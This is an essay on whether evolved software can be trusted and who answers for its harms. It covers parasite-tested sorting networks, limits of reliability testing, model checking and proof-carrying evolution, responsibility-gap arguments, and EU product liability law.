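Many people who use an evolved program don't need an explanation of it, as long as it works. The computer scientist Danny Hillis, who co-founded the computer maker Thinking Machines, took this view in the 1990s. He evolved programs that sorted words or numbers. In *Close to the Singularity* (1995), he described one that alphabetised perfectly and was much more efficient than anything he could have written by hand, though he couldn't say how it worked. In *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 2016, he said that he could see every line of such programs but couldn't explain why those instructions sorted numbers.

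Hillis relied on testing instead, and he thought the same approach could produce software for flying planes. He proposed evolving it while small hostile programs tried to crash the plane. Programmers would improve the hostile programs instead of checking code. He said he would rather fly on a plane running software that had survived such attacks than on one running software he had written himself.

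Some people find it frightening that a program nobody understands might fly a plane. Hillis replied that passengers already trust human pilots, whose brains are also products of evolution and learning that nobody can explain. He had much less confidence in the plane itself, which many smart engineers had designed precisely.

David Ackley, another computer scientist, called correctness a property of small systems and predicted that survivability would replace it in large ones. In his view, a very large program would spend 99 per cent of its computing time keeping itself going and 1 per cent on its users' tasks. Survivability is a reasonable goal for a telephone network, where losing a few calls is much better than losing all of them, but a poor one for a payroll program, which could run for years without a break while paying people the wrong amounts.

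### Evolving the tests as well

Hillis's best-known experiment involved sorting networks, which are much more restricted than the sorting programs in his interviews. A sorting network makes a fixed sequence of comparisons, whatever the numbers are. Each comparison swaps the numbers at two positions in a list if they are in the wrong order. For example, a network can sort any three numbers by comparing positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. The list 3, 2, 1 becomes 2, 3, 1, then 2, 1, 3, and finally 1, 2, 3.

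Researchers had spent years looking for the shortest network that sorts 16 numbers. Hillis (1990), in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, compared their results with his own:

| Network for 16 numbers | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Bose and Nelson, 1962 | 65 |
| Batcher, and independently Floyd and Knuth, 1964 | 63 |
| Shapiro, 1969 | 62 |
| Green, 1969 | 60 |
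| Evolved against random tests | 65 |
| Evolved against evolving tests | 61 |

He evolved 65,536 networks at a time, for up to 5,000 generations. All began with the same 32 comparisons, which he took from the best human designs, and the computer filled in the rest at random. At first he scored each network by the share of randomly sampled lists it sorted correctly. After a few generations, nearly all the networks passed most of the tests, so the tests no longer helped tell good networks from slightly better ones. The population also tended to settle on a fairly good design that no small change would improve.

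Hillis then added a second population, which he called parasites. Each parasite was a group of 10 to 20 test lists, and it scored a point for every list that its paired network failed to sort. If many networks shared a flaw, parasites that exposed it multiplied, and networks with the flaw then became less common. Hillis says these runs were consistently better and faster, although he gives only the best result for each method. In Web of Stories' *The two-dimensional landscape of evolution*, he describes using evolved test cases in the same way to find bugs in his sorting programs.

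Surviving the parasites doesn't prove that a network is correct. Each network is tested on only a few lists in each generation, and parasites gain most by exploiting flaws that are common among the networks around them. A flaw that affects one network on one unusual list may go unnoticed.

### Proving that a network sorts everything

A complete test can show whether a sorting network sorts every input correctly. According to the zero-one principle, a network that correctly sorts every list of zeros and ones will correctly sort any list. For a network with 16 inputs, it is therefore enough to test 2¹⁶ = 65,536 lists instead of the roughly 21 trillion possible orders of 16 different numbers. A computer can do this in less than a second.

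A network that sorts every list of zeros and ones sorts every list of numbers, because any network that fails on numbers must also fail on some list of zeros and ones. When a network fails, it puts a larger number ahead of a smaller one. For example, without its last comparison, the three-number network turns 7, 4, 2 into 4, 2, 7, with 4 ahead of 2. Replacing every number greater than 2 with 1 and every other number with 0 changes the input to 1, 1, 0. If one number is at least as large as another, its replacement is too, so each comparison puts the replacements where it would have put the numbers. The output is therefore 1, 0, 1, which is also in the wrong order.

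With this test, someone can be certain that Hillis's 61-comparison network works without knowing why its comparisons are in that order. They can also find out what would happen if any one comparison were missing, by running about four million tests. But both checks rely on a fact about sorting networks in general, and somebody had to understand that fact before anyone could check a particular network this way.

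The same shortcut doesn't work for Hillis's sorting programs, because a program can do different things with different numbers. A program that sorts every list correctly except those containing the number 512 would pass all the tests with zeros and ones. Even for networks, the number of tests soon becomes too large. At a million tests a second, a network for 32 numbers takes 72 minutes to check and one for 64 numbers takes about 580,000 years.

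### How much a clean test record is worth

Flight software reads its sensors many times a second, so nobody can try every sequence of readings it might receive. Engineers can only test a sample and estimate how often the software will fail. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how much testing that estimate would take.

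Suppose a program has a constant failure rate of λ per hour. Its chance of running for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). If λ is 3/t, this chance is e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. So if a program has run for t hours without failing, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 3/t. Turning this round gives the testing needed to support a given rate:

| Failure rate to rule out | Hours without failure | With one copy | With 10,000 copies |
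|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand per hour | 3,000 | 4 months | 18 minutes |
| 1 in a million per hour | 3 million | 342 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 34 years |

Testing many copies at once saves time only if faults don't depend on how long a copy has been running. Ten thousand copies that each run for 18 minutes will never reveal a counter that overflows after a day.

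Butler and Finelli write that life-critical systems have typically needed a chance of failure between one in ten million and one in a billion on missions of one to ten hours. At one in a billion over ten hours, a single copy would run for more than a million years on average before failing. They conclude that tests can't establish such reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the safety standard IEC 61508 acknowledges this difficulty, yet highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level.

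Engineers might try to learn more from fewer tests by repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on six programs. In one of them, successive repairs had reduced the chance of failure from 98 per cent per input to less than 0.1 per cent. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

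Another idea is to run three different programs and use the majority output. If each fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. However, when Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program, written by different people, on a million inputs, shared failures were much more common than independence would predict. Genetic programming could easily produce 27 versions, but if they all evolved on the same examples, they would probably share some weaknesses too.

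Testing is more promising for programs that make few decisions. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the required testing time falls from a million years to about 1.3 years. An evolved rule for planning tomorrow's deliveries might meet these conditions, but an autopilot doesn't.

All these limits apply equally to software that people write. Engineers can't test conventional flight software for a billion hours either, so they must rely partly on reasoning about its design. They can't do much of that reasoning for a program they don't understand, so the same test record leaves more doubt about an evolved autopilot than about a well-documented one written by people.

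If tests by parasites find no faults, that result can't be translated into a failure rate. The 3/t rule assumes that the tests resemble normal use, whereas parasites search for conditions that make the software fail. They are well worth using, because they may find a fault in minutes that would take centuries to turn up in normal use. But they can vary only what the programmer lets them vary. If they can change the wind but not block a sensor, the software may evolve with no ability to handle a blocked sensor.

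Hillis's pilot has the same problem. A pilot who has flown 1,500 hours without an accident has shown only that their accident rate is probably below one in 500 hours, which is not nearly good enough. Passengers trust new pilots mainly because similar people with similar training have flown safely for a very long time. An evolved program has no such predecessors, but its copies are identical, so each safe hour flown by one copy is evidence about all the others. People could eventually trust a program as they trust pilots, but the first to fly with it would have to do so without that evidence.

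### Computational reliabilism

Computer simulations, which may carry out billions of steps, raise a similar problem for philosophers of science. Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to someone who doesn't know all the elements that matter for justifying its result. It is essentially opaque if that person couldn't possibly know them all. Taken strictly, these definitions seem to imply that scientists aren't justified in believing most of their computers' results.

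Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, argue that scientists can be justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, meaning that most of its results are trustworthy. This position, which they call computational reliabilism, is based on Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman doesn't require the believer to know that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek expect scientists to have reasons for thinking it is.

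They describe four sources of such reasons. Verification checks that the program solves the intended equations, and validation compares its results with the world. Robustness analysis checks whether different models agree. The other two sources are a history of successes and failures, and the knowledge of experts. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán later extended the account from simulations to algorithms in general.

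These sources can support trust in an evolved program, but some of them are weak. Often the fitness function is the only thing to verify the program against. Programs from different runs are easy to compare, but their agreement means less if they all evolved on the same tests. A new program has no track record. Experts may be unable to assess its code, but they can still say which situations it should be tested in.

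Durán and Formanek also accept that the reasons themselves need support. If a simulation depends on random numbers, for instance, nobody should trust it unless the program that generates them is reliable, and we then need a reason to believe that it is. They admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. Evolved tests add another link, since someone who trusts a program because it survived its parasites also has to trust the parasites as tests.

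Julian Newman objects that opacity is mostly a symptom of poor engineering. He argues that well-designed software has a modular structure that helps people find and correct errors. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates opacity, because a programmer who uses a module usually can't see the details inside it. This is true, but the programmer can inspect the module when something goes wrong. That isn't possible with a tangled evolved program, so Newman's argument is a fair reason to avoid using one where a modular program would work.

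Humphreys raises a different objection, about rare but very serious errors. Suppose the police use a program that almost always recognises the right suspect, and one day it picks out an innocent person. Its success rate hardly changes, but one might well stop calling it reliable. Durán has defended reliabilism against this objection. Still, a success rate alone isn't enough to decide whether to use a program. One error in a million is fine when a program sorts names for a mailing list, but may be too many when an autopilot lands planes and the error is fatal. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* adds that people who have to act responsibly can't simply assume a result is correct, because a mistake could have serious moral and legal consequences.

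### When a test fails but nobody can find the fault

Validation may show that a program is wrong without showing where. The philosopher Johannes Lenhard argues that complex simulations are prone to this problem even if people designed them in modules, because ordinary work on them erodes the modularity. Modellers tune a simulation's parameters until the overall results match observations. They also add kludges, which are fixes that improve the results without a principled reason. Either practice can compensate for an error in one module by changing another, after which neither module can be judged on its own.

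A baker whose oven runs too hot might compensate by taking the bread out early. The bread is good, so nobody notices that both the temperature and the baking time are wrong. If an electrician then corrects the thermostat, the bread comes out underdone, even though the repair was right. And if the bread starts to burn, the baker can't tell by tasting it which of the two settings to change.

An evolutionary run is tuning and kludging from beginning to end. The fitness function scores only a program's output, so a program with two errors that cancel out scores as well as one with no errors. The simulations Lenhard discusses at least started with modules that each had an intended job, whereas an evolved program may never have had such modules.

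Julie Jebeile and Vincent Ardourel dispute the general claim that people can test a simulation only as a whole. They argue that modellers can check the calculations separately from checking the model against the world, to a degree that varies by field. For example, if modellers know the exact answer to a simple case, they can use it to test the calculations before they ask whether the equations describe reality.

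This works for an evolved program only if something inside it has a known right answer, as the oven's temperature does. Robby has no such quantity between its single moves and its total score. But people who set up an evolutionary run can provide one by writing part of the program themselves, as they do with FunSearch. An engineer who finds a fault can then test the human-written part separately and at least learn whether the fault lies in the evolved function.

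### Checking every possible run

Katz and Peled (2014), in *Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking*, score candidate programs with a model checker instead of testing them on a sample of inputs. A model checker explores every state a program can reach and determines whether a stated property always holds.

One of Katz and Peled's tasks was mutual exclusion. Two processes, numbered 0 and 1, share a resource, such as a printer. They must never use it at the same time, and neither should have to wait forever. Katz and Peled wrote these requirements in a formal language and used genetic programming to find the instructions each process follows before and after printing.

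Katz and Peled graded programs on each requirement using four levels, from never meeting it to always meeting it. The two middle levels were for programs that meet the requirement in some runs and programs that fail only if they keep making unlucky choices forever. With only pass or fail results from the model checker, nearly every early candidate would have failed, and selection would have had little basis for choosing among them. Safety requirements came first in the scoring, so a program got no credit for letting everyone print eventually if it sometimes let both print at once.

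After they started the search from a known algorithm and allowed a new operation, it found this one:

```
wants[me] = 1
turn = me
wait while wants[other] != not1(turn)
    (use the printer)
wants[me] = 0
```

Here not1 leaves the value of turn unchanged for process 0 and reverses it for process 1. Process 0 can therefore print when wants[1] equals turn, and process 1 can print when wants[0] differs from turn. The table shows what happens once both processes have set their values.

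| Who wants to print | turn | Process 0 | Process 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only process 0 | 0 | prints, since 0 = 0 | |
| Only process 1 | 1 | | prints, since 0 ≠ 1 |
| Both, and process 0 set turn last | 0 | waits, since 1 ≠ 0 | prints, since 1 ≠ 0 |
| Both, and process 1 set turn last | 1 | prints, since 1 = 1 | waits, since 1 = 1 |

Peterson's algorithm needs two conditions to do this, whereas the evolved one uses a single comparison in place of both, which makes it shorter but harder to follow. The table also omits the moments when a process has set one value but not yet the other, where human programmers often make mistakes. A model checker covers these too. Each of the two processes can be at six points in its cycle, and they share three bits, so the system has at most 6 × 6 × 8 = 288 states.

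A model checker can also produce a counterexample, a run in which the program fails. Adding each counterexample to the tests forces later candidates to handle it. This resembles Hillis's parasites, but unlike the parasites, which can miss failures, a model checker that finds no counterexample has shown that none exists.

Such proofs are possible only for fairly small systems. Katz and Peled explain that most interesting programs must work for any number of processes or a list of any length, and no general method can check all these cases. They therefore check every possibility for many particular sizes and accept a candidate that passes. They regard this as strong evidence that the program works for other sizes, but not as a guarantee.

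### Evolving a design together with its proof

Another approach is to make each candidate include a certificate that can be used to prove it works. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026) does this for spacecraft controllers. Each candidate consists of numbers that determine how the spacecraft fires its thrusters and numbers that define the certificate. A language model proposes some candidates, and random mutation produces the rest.

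In the docking problem, the certificate is a formula V that turns the spacecraft's position and velocity into a single number. V is zero when the spacecraft is at rest at the target and positive everywhere else. If V provably falls by at least a fixed percentage at every step, the spacecraft must reach the target. For example, if V starts at 100 and falls by at least 10 per cent each step, it will be below 1 after 44 steps, since 0.9⁴⁴ is slightly less than 0.01. This holds for every starting point where V is at most 100, so nobody has to simulate them one by one.

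The computer checks the docking certificates with exact fractions, so rounding errors can't make a false certificate look valid. For the best designs, it also writes a proof that the proof-checking program Lean checks step by step. In another problem, where a spacecraft chases a moving target, the proof covers every move the target could make within a limit on its thrust, while simulations could try only some of them.

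The most useful result for evolved software comes from an experiment by Jain and colleagues on when to check candidates. They ran the docking search with and without priority for certified candidates, keeping the objective and mutations the same. Every run with that priority produced new certified designs, while none of the runs without it did. They then looked for certificates for the 9,399 controllers from the unchecked search and found them for only two. The others weren't necessarily unsafe, since they may have needed a different kind of certificate. But a provable design is unlikely to turn up by accident, so anyone who wants one should make provability part of the selection.

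So far, the method has evolved only the numbers in controllers and certificates whose form people chose, which gives the designs much more structure than evolved programs usually have. The search also didn't always beat human work. In a problem about turning a spacecraft to the right orientation, the guarantee for a hand-tuned controller covered errors of up to 126.9 degrees, while the best search methods typically reached about 105.

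The guarantees also apply to a mathematical model of the spacecraft, not to the spacecraft itself. The basic docking model places no limit on thrust, although Jain and colleagues proved some further results for limited thrusters. In the pursuit problem, the ranking of the best designs changed when they used a different approximation of the motion between steps. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the model, but engineers still have to decide whether the model is good enough.

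Requiring proofs can leave evolution with very little useful variation to select from. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) describes a side experiment in which a language model tried to evolve a better proven bound on a mathematical constant. Of 103 programs, 88 passed the proof check with the same bound they started from, and the other 15 failed. The model made only cosmetic changes and never attempted a different proof. This was a single run, so another set-up might do better.

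Some researchers apply proof to the search itself. *Agentic Algorithm Design* (2026) uses language models to prove in Lean how long evolutionary algorithms take. These proofs don't establish whether the programs that the algorithms produce are correct.

A person also has to state correctly what the proof should establish. *FormalEvolve* (2026) evolves these statements, using a language model to translate mathematical claims from ordinary language into Lean and leaving the proofs for later. Lean can check whether a statement is well formed, but not whether it means the same as the original claim. For example, if someone asks for a program that sorts a list, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

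## Whether designers still control and answer for what they evolved

Tests and proofs can show whether a program does what people asked for, but people still have to decide what to ask for, and somebody may have to answer for any harm the program causes. Some early enthusiasts for artificial evolution expected designers to lose part of this role. Kevin Kelly, a journalist who interviewed many of them, concluded in 1994 that people who evolve software trade control for power, giving up some precision and predictability to get programs they could not have written.

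The biologist Tom Ray, who had filled a simulated world with self-copying programs, told Kelly that people give up some control over an evolving system. Ray's programs were good at devising tricks, but he couldn't tell them which trick to work on next. At a lecture by the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, a student asked how to prevent evolution from producing things nobody wants. Kauffman replied, "You can't." Kelly explained that people can breed for a narrowly defined goal, but a list of everything they would find unacceptable is too long to write.

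Ralph Merkle, who was working on molecular machines that could copy themselves, decided he didn't want them to evolve. He suggested international rules against letting them recombine. Choosing whether to let something evolve is also a kind of control, and everyone who sets up an evolutionary run has that choice before it starts.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

If designers lose control of a program, it may be unfair to hold them responsible for what it does. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued this for machines that learn or evolve:

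1. It is just to hold someone responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it.
2. To control a machine, a person must be able to predict what it will do.
3. The makers and operators of learning and evolving machines can't predict what these machines will do.
4. Therefore, for some of the harm that such machines cause, it is unjust to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias supports the first two premises with the example of an operating manual, which describes how a machine will behave and so passes control, and responsibility with it, from the manufacturer to the owner. The same happens without a written manual if everyone knows how a thing works. If a candle burns normally and the owner sets the house on fire with it, the owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps changing its own behaviour.

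One of Matthias's examples is AIBO, a robot dog that Sony began selling in 1999. Researchers had used evolution to find ways for it to walk. Matthias imagines an advanced version that keeps adjusting its walk in its owners' flat, discovers that galloping saves battery power, and injures a small child while galloping. Neither Sony nor the parents chose the gallop, so he asks whether anyone can justly be held responsible for the injury.

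Matthias also describes how the programmer's role has changed. A traditional programmer is a coder, who writes every statement and can find and correct every error. Someone who trains a neural network still chooses its architecture, and someone who uses a genetic algorithm still defines the symbols and their meanings. In genetic programming, he says, the programmer loses even this minimal control and becomes a creator of "software organisms". A later chapter, *From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009), proposes five criteria for holding such machines themselves responsible in a purely legal sense.

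### What the designer still decides

Matthias is wrong about genetic programming. Koza and Poli's list of the user's tasks shows that the user chooses the functions and terminals, which are symbols with fixed meanings. The user also makes many other decisions, which the table lists for a program that controls the valve filling a water tank on the roof of a block of flats.

| Decision | Example | What the designer controls |
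|---|---|---|
| Representation | No instruction opens the valve beyond 80 per cent | Which actions are possible |
| Fitness function | Points for a nearly full tank, a penalty for overflow | Which results selection favours |
| Variation | The rates of mutation and crossover | How widely the search explores |
| Test conditions | Heavy demand, low pressure, a blocked sensor | Where good behaviour counts |
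| Stopping | After 500 generations | How long the search continues |
| Final program | The runner-up, because it copes better with a blocked sensor | Which candidate people use |
| Deployment | One building, with an overflow alarm | How much harm a mistake can do |
| Withdrawal | A return to filling the tank by hand | How long the harm can go on |

The representation gives the strongest control because it applies to every candidate, including those nobody has tested. But it restricts only single actions, not their cumulative effect. If a tank holds 10,000 litres and the fully open valve lets in 100 litres a minute, a valve open to 80 per cent will still overflow an empty tank after 125 minutes if nobody draws water.

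The fitness function gives weaker control, since it can only make some results more likely than others. Kauffman's answer to the student is right about this decision, because nobody can write a penalty for every possible side effect. But designers can prevent some side effects without relying on selection. A float switch that cuts off the supply when the tank is full will prevent an overflow whatever the evolved program does, and a plumber can install one without knowing anything about the program. The switch doesn't protect against dangers that nobody thought of, such as a valve that opens and closes so often that it wears out within a month.

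Designers can affect how the search proceeds through variation and stopping, but this gives them little idea of where it will end up. The loss of control that Ray described is greatest during the search. Designers control its product by choosing the final program, deploying it and withdrawing it. Ray couldn't choose which trick his programs would develop next, but he could decide whether to use any of the programs.

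Designers can therefore keep a program within many limits and can usually stop it. Correcting it predictably is hardest, because if the program is as tangled as Robby, they may have to evolve a new one instead of repairing a part. They also need something to use in its place before they can withdraw it. The tenants can manage for a day with someone filling the tank by hand, but an airline can't switch off its autopilot software during a landing unless the pilots can take over.

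### Whether control requires prediction

Matthias's second premise requires more than people usually need to control something. A dog owner can't predict when the dog will lunge at a passing cyclist, but can keep it on a short lead. People can also be responsible for risks when they can't predict individual events. A firework manufacturer may know that one rocket in a thousand flies sideways, but not which one, and is still responsible for telling customers how far away to stand.

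Matthias rejects predictions of this statistical kind. He writes that even if 97 per cent of elevators work almost perfectly, this is no guarantee against errors, so it doesn't help us assign responsibility for one. He accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling elevators without proper warnings about their dangers, but he treats this as a separate matter and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell.

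Perhaps nobody could have predicted the robot dog's gallop. But a designer who lets a robot experiment with its walk to save battery power can ask whether some ways of walking would be dangerous near children, and can limit its speed. To do this, the designer needs to foresee a kind of harm, but not the particular movement that would cause it.

The philosopher Peter Königs makes a similar point about self-driving cars. In passages quoted in Champagne's *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), Königs writes that a vehicle's unpredictability doesn't free its engineer from responsibility, and that engineers should do more to foresee and limit the risk of harm. Champagne objects that nobody can foresee what a truly autonomous robot will do, meaning one whose actions are causally disconnected from its makers. He says that only this strict kind of autonomy creates responsibility gaps.

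This definition doesn't fit evolved software. The tank controller behaves as it does partly because someone rewarded a nearly full tank and forgot about wear on the valve. Champagne says that a robot isn't truly autonomous if its manufacturer had some input into the particular deed. By that standard, evolved programs of this sort create no responsibility gap, though the robots he has in mind, which he says nobody has built yet, might.

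### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give a fuller account of control that doesn't depend on predicting every action. They wrote mainly about weapons but intended the account to apply more widely. It sets two necessary conditions for control, called tracking and tracing.

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons, so that its behaviour would change accordingly if those facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that seemed to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It was actually detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

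People can test for tracking by changing a program's circumstances and watching what it does, even if they don't understand its code. Robby's evolved strategy tracks Mitchell's wish to have the cans collected, but only on the ordinary grid. Its score collapsed when Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen added walls. Designers can respond to such a result by improving the program or by restricting where people use it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest giving self-driving cars separate lanes if they can't deal safely with cyclists.

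The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and how it might affect the world. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly blame them for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that a responsibility gap can arise even if nobody means any harm. In their example, a weapon's programmers and the commanders who use it each meet only half of the condition. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for using it properly. The commanders accept the responsibility but think the weapon is more capable than it is.

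The same thing could easily happen with the water tank. The team that evolved the controller knows it was never tested with a blocked sensor, but thinks floods are the landlord's responsibility. The landlord accepts that responsibility but has never heard of the sensor problem. The team could warn the landlord in one page of instructions, which they could write without deciphering the program.

How far evolved programs can meet the tracing condition depends on how much people need to understand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require an understanding of the system's capabilities and effects, which testing can partly provide. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts the two conditions to scientific research and is stricter, holding that tracing fails if people can't understand how the behaviour unfolds. It also treats control as a matter of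 degree, so researchers who use a nonmodular program have less control than those who use a program they can follow. This stricter version seems right for science, where people want to know why a result holds, but the landlord mainly needs to know when the tank might flood.

### Programs that keep evolving in use

Matthias's third premise, that makers can't predict what their machines will do, combines two questions: which program an evolutionary run will produce, and what that program will do once someone has chosen it. Mitchell couldn't have known before the run that Robby would use cans as markers. But she could watch the finished strategy on as many grids as she liked, and if Robby had been a product, she could have done so before selling it.

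If people freeze an evolved program after the evolutionary run, its code doesn't change between the last test and an accident. Engineers can test it in advance on any input they think of. Sometimes they can check every state it can reach, as Katz and Peled did for their evolved printer-sharing algorithm with two processes. Anyone can also print a frozen program's code, so Matthias's claim that the creator of software organisms doesn't know their exact coding is false for such programs. Matthias's further claim that the creator can't check the code for errors is sometimes false for them too.

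Matthias's premise is much stronger for programs that keep changing while in use. He describes an office tower with 90 floors and 16 elevators. Idle elevators should wait on floor 34 during a week-long conference there, but not after it ends. The system can learn this only by trial and error, so Matthias regards errors as a necessary feature rather than a flaw in the product. If the elevators adapted by evolution, the system would have to test altered rules on real passengers. Most changes to a good program make it worse, so some passengers would wait longer for the benefit of later ones.

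Continuing evolution also reduces the value of a good test record. Under the 3/t rule, the value of a clean record depends on t, the number of hours without a failure. For a frozen program, t keeps growing. If the program changes every night, t starts again from zero each morning:

| Program | Longest record of one version | Failure rate ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, one copy, 3,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 1 in 1,000 per hour |
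| Changes nightly, one copy | 24 hours | 1 in 8 per hour |
| Changes nightly, 10,000 identical copies | 240,000 hours | 1 in 80,000 per hour |
| Changes nightly, 10,000 copies that evolve separately | 24 hours | 1 in 8 per hour |

These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because today's version usually resembles yesterday's, so some of the old evidence still applies. But it is hard to say how much, because a single mutation can ruin a program.

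Designers can recover most of the lost control by letting the program evolve in a simulator and installing a new version only after it passes a fixed set of tests. They can also keep the previous version in case the new one goes wrong. Testing slows adaptation, so if the tests take a day, the elevators will adjust to the conference a day late.

A lot of evolved software doesn't need to learn in use. The scheduling rule that Google deployed in its data centres, for instance, is a fixed formula. So whether a program goes on evolving is usually also the designer's decision, and the designer can be responsible for it. Matthias thinks that society can't do without machines that learn in use, and he may be right about some tasks.

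Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain this kind of responsibility with the case of a drunk driver, who may have had no real control at the moment of the crash but chose to drink knowing they would drive. The comparison is limited because the driver did something wrong beforehand, and a company that tests its elevators carefully, warns its customers and then lets the elevators adapt may not have. In that case we can trace an accident to a decision without finding anyone to blame.

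### Answering for harm without being at fault

Matthias's argument is strongest when everyone was careful, nobody could reasonably have foreseen the failure, and someone still got hurt. But such cases are not new. He himself describes a technician who loses a remotely controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay. He says that nobody is responsible and society as a whole bears the cost, but he worries that learning machines will make such cases much more common.

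Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* challenges the first premise of the argument. It focuses on answerability, the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to the people it harmed. He argues that someone is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did everything they should have done.

His main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. Most of us would be appalled if the driver told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened, even if he can say little more than that he did his best and could not have prevented it.

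Kiener thinks the same applies to everyone who contributes to an accident with an AI system, including developers, testers and users. Suppose the water tank floods because the evolved controller can't handle a blocked sensor and the landlord has fitted a cheap sensor that clogs. Neither fault would have caused the flood alone, but Kiener would hold both the designer and the landlord responsible, so there is an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) likewise argues that computing professionals must take responsibility for systems they design, even if they aren't to blame for the harm.

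This is a convincing account of what designers owe to people who are hurt, though Kiener admits that the argument isn't conclusive. The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the lorry driver is answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect any judgement he made. Kiener's argument also leaves Matthias's claim about blame largely unchallenged, since Kiener agrees that the driver deserves none. *Responsibility gaps and technology* traces much of the current dispute to an older one, about how much resentment, praise and similar reactions should matter in a theory of responsibility.

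A designer may also be unable to explain fully what a program did. The designer of the tank controller can say what they rewarded and what they tested, but perhaps not why the valve opened at three in the morning. Kiener doesn't require a detailed explanation, but the tenants may want one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. A nonmodular program makes it especially hard to explain to people what happened, even when it is clear who was careless.

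Other philosophers deny that technology creates a responsibility gap. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argued in 2017 that our established ways of assigning responsibility are adequate for these machines, and Daniel Tigard defended a similar view in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues against Matthias that developers who can't tell exactly what a system will decide have a duty to think even harder than other designers about what might go wrong, and that those who neglect this duty can't use the program's unpredictability as an excuse.

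The same chapter warns against mistaking shared responsibility for a responsibility gap. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, nearly 200 people died. A crew member had left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design was poor. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to work out who was responsible for what. An evolved program can cause the same difficulty if one team writes the fitness function, another builds the simulator and a third installs the result.

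*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) takes the opposite position and claims to prove that accountability is impossible under certain formal conditions. Such a proof applies to a particular group of people and programs only if they meet those conditions, so it can't establish an accountability gap for evolved software in general. Designers may also be able to arrange their work so that the conditions aren't met.

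### Whether a remaining gap would matter

Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may sometimes arise but thinks we needn't be very concerned about them, because they occur only if nobody was careless or malicious. Careless people can still be blamed, so everyone still has a reason to be careful. Champagne replies that this position makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody, because responsibility is good and a lack of it must therefore be bad.

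Champagne's reply depends too much on the word "gap". People don't usually think justice has failed when lightning burns down a barn and nobody is to blame, although they may want the farmer to have insurance. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* even argues that some gaps are welcome. Königs's position has a more practical weakness. People are careful partly because others may find out if they weren't, which is harder when nobody can find the fault in a program. A court may not be able to tell a careful but unlucky designer from a careless one.

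### Compensation under European law

A court can sometimes order compensation without settling who is to blame. *(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?* argues that decisions about compensation and blame require different information, and that neither decision determines the other.

European product liability law already separates liability from control. The European Union's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853, which counts software as a product, is due to apply to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, people can claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was at fault. When judging whether a product is defective, a court has to consider the product's ability to keep learning after its release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected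 behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

Claimants normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or a link is likely, the court must presume it. The manufacturer may then try to prove otherwise. Courts can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it doesn't. The parents in Matthias's example could argue that a toy that gallops into small children is less safe than people are entitled to expect. They wouldn't have to explain how the robot dog came to gallop.

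Manufacturers keep one defence that may be important for evolved software. They are generally not liable if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may restrict this defence. It depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what the manufacturer knew, so failing to foresee a behaviour isn't enough. A company that never tried its controller with a blocked sensor, for example, couldn't rely on it.

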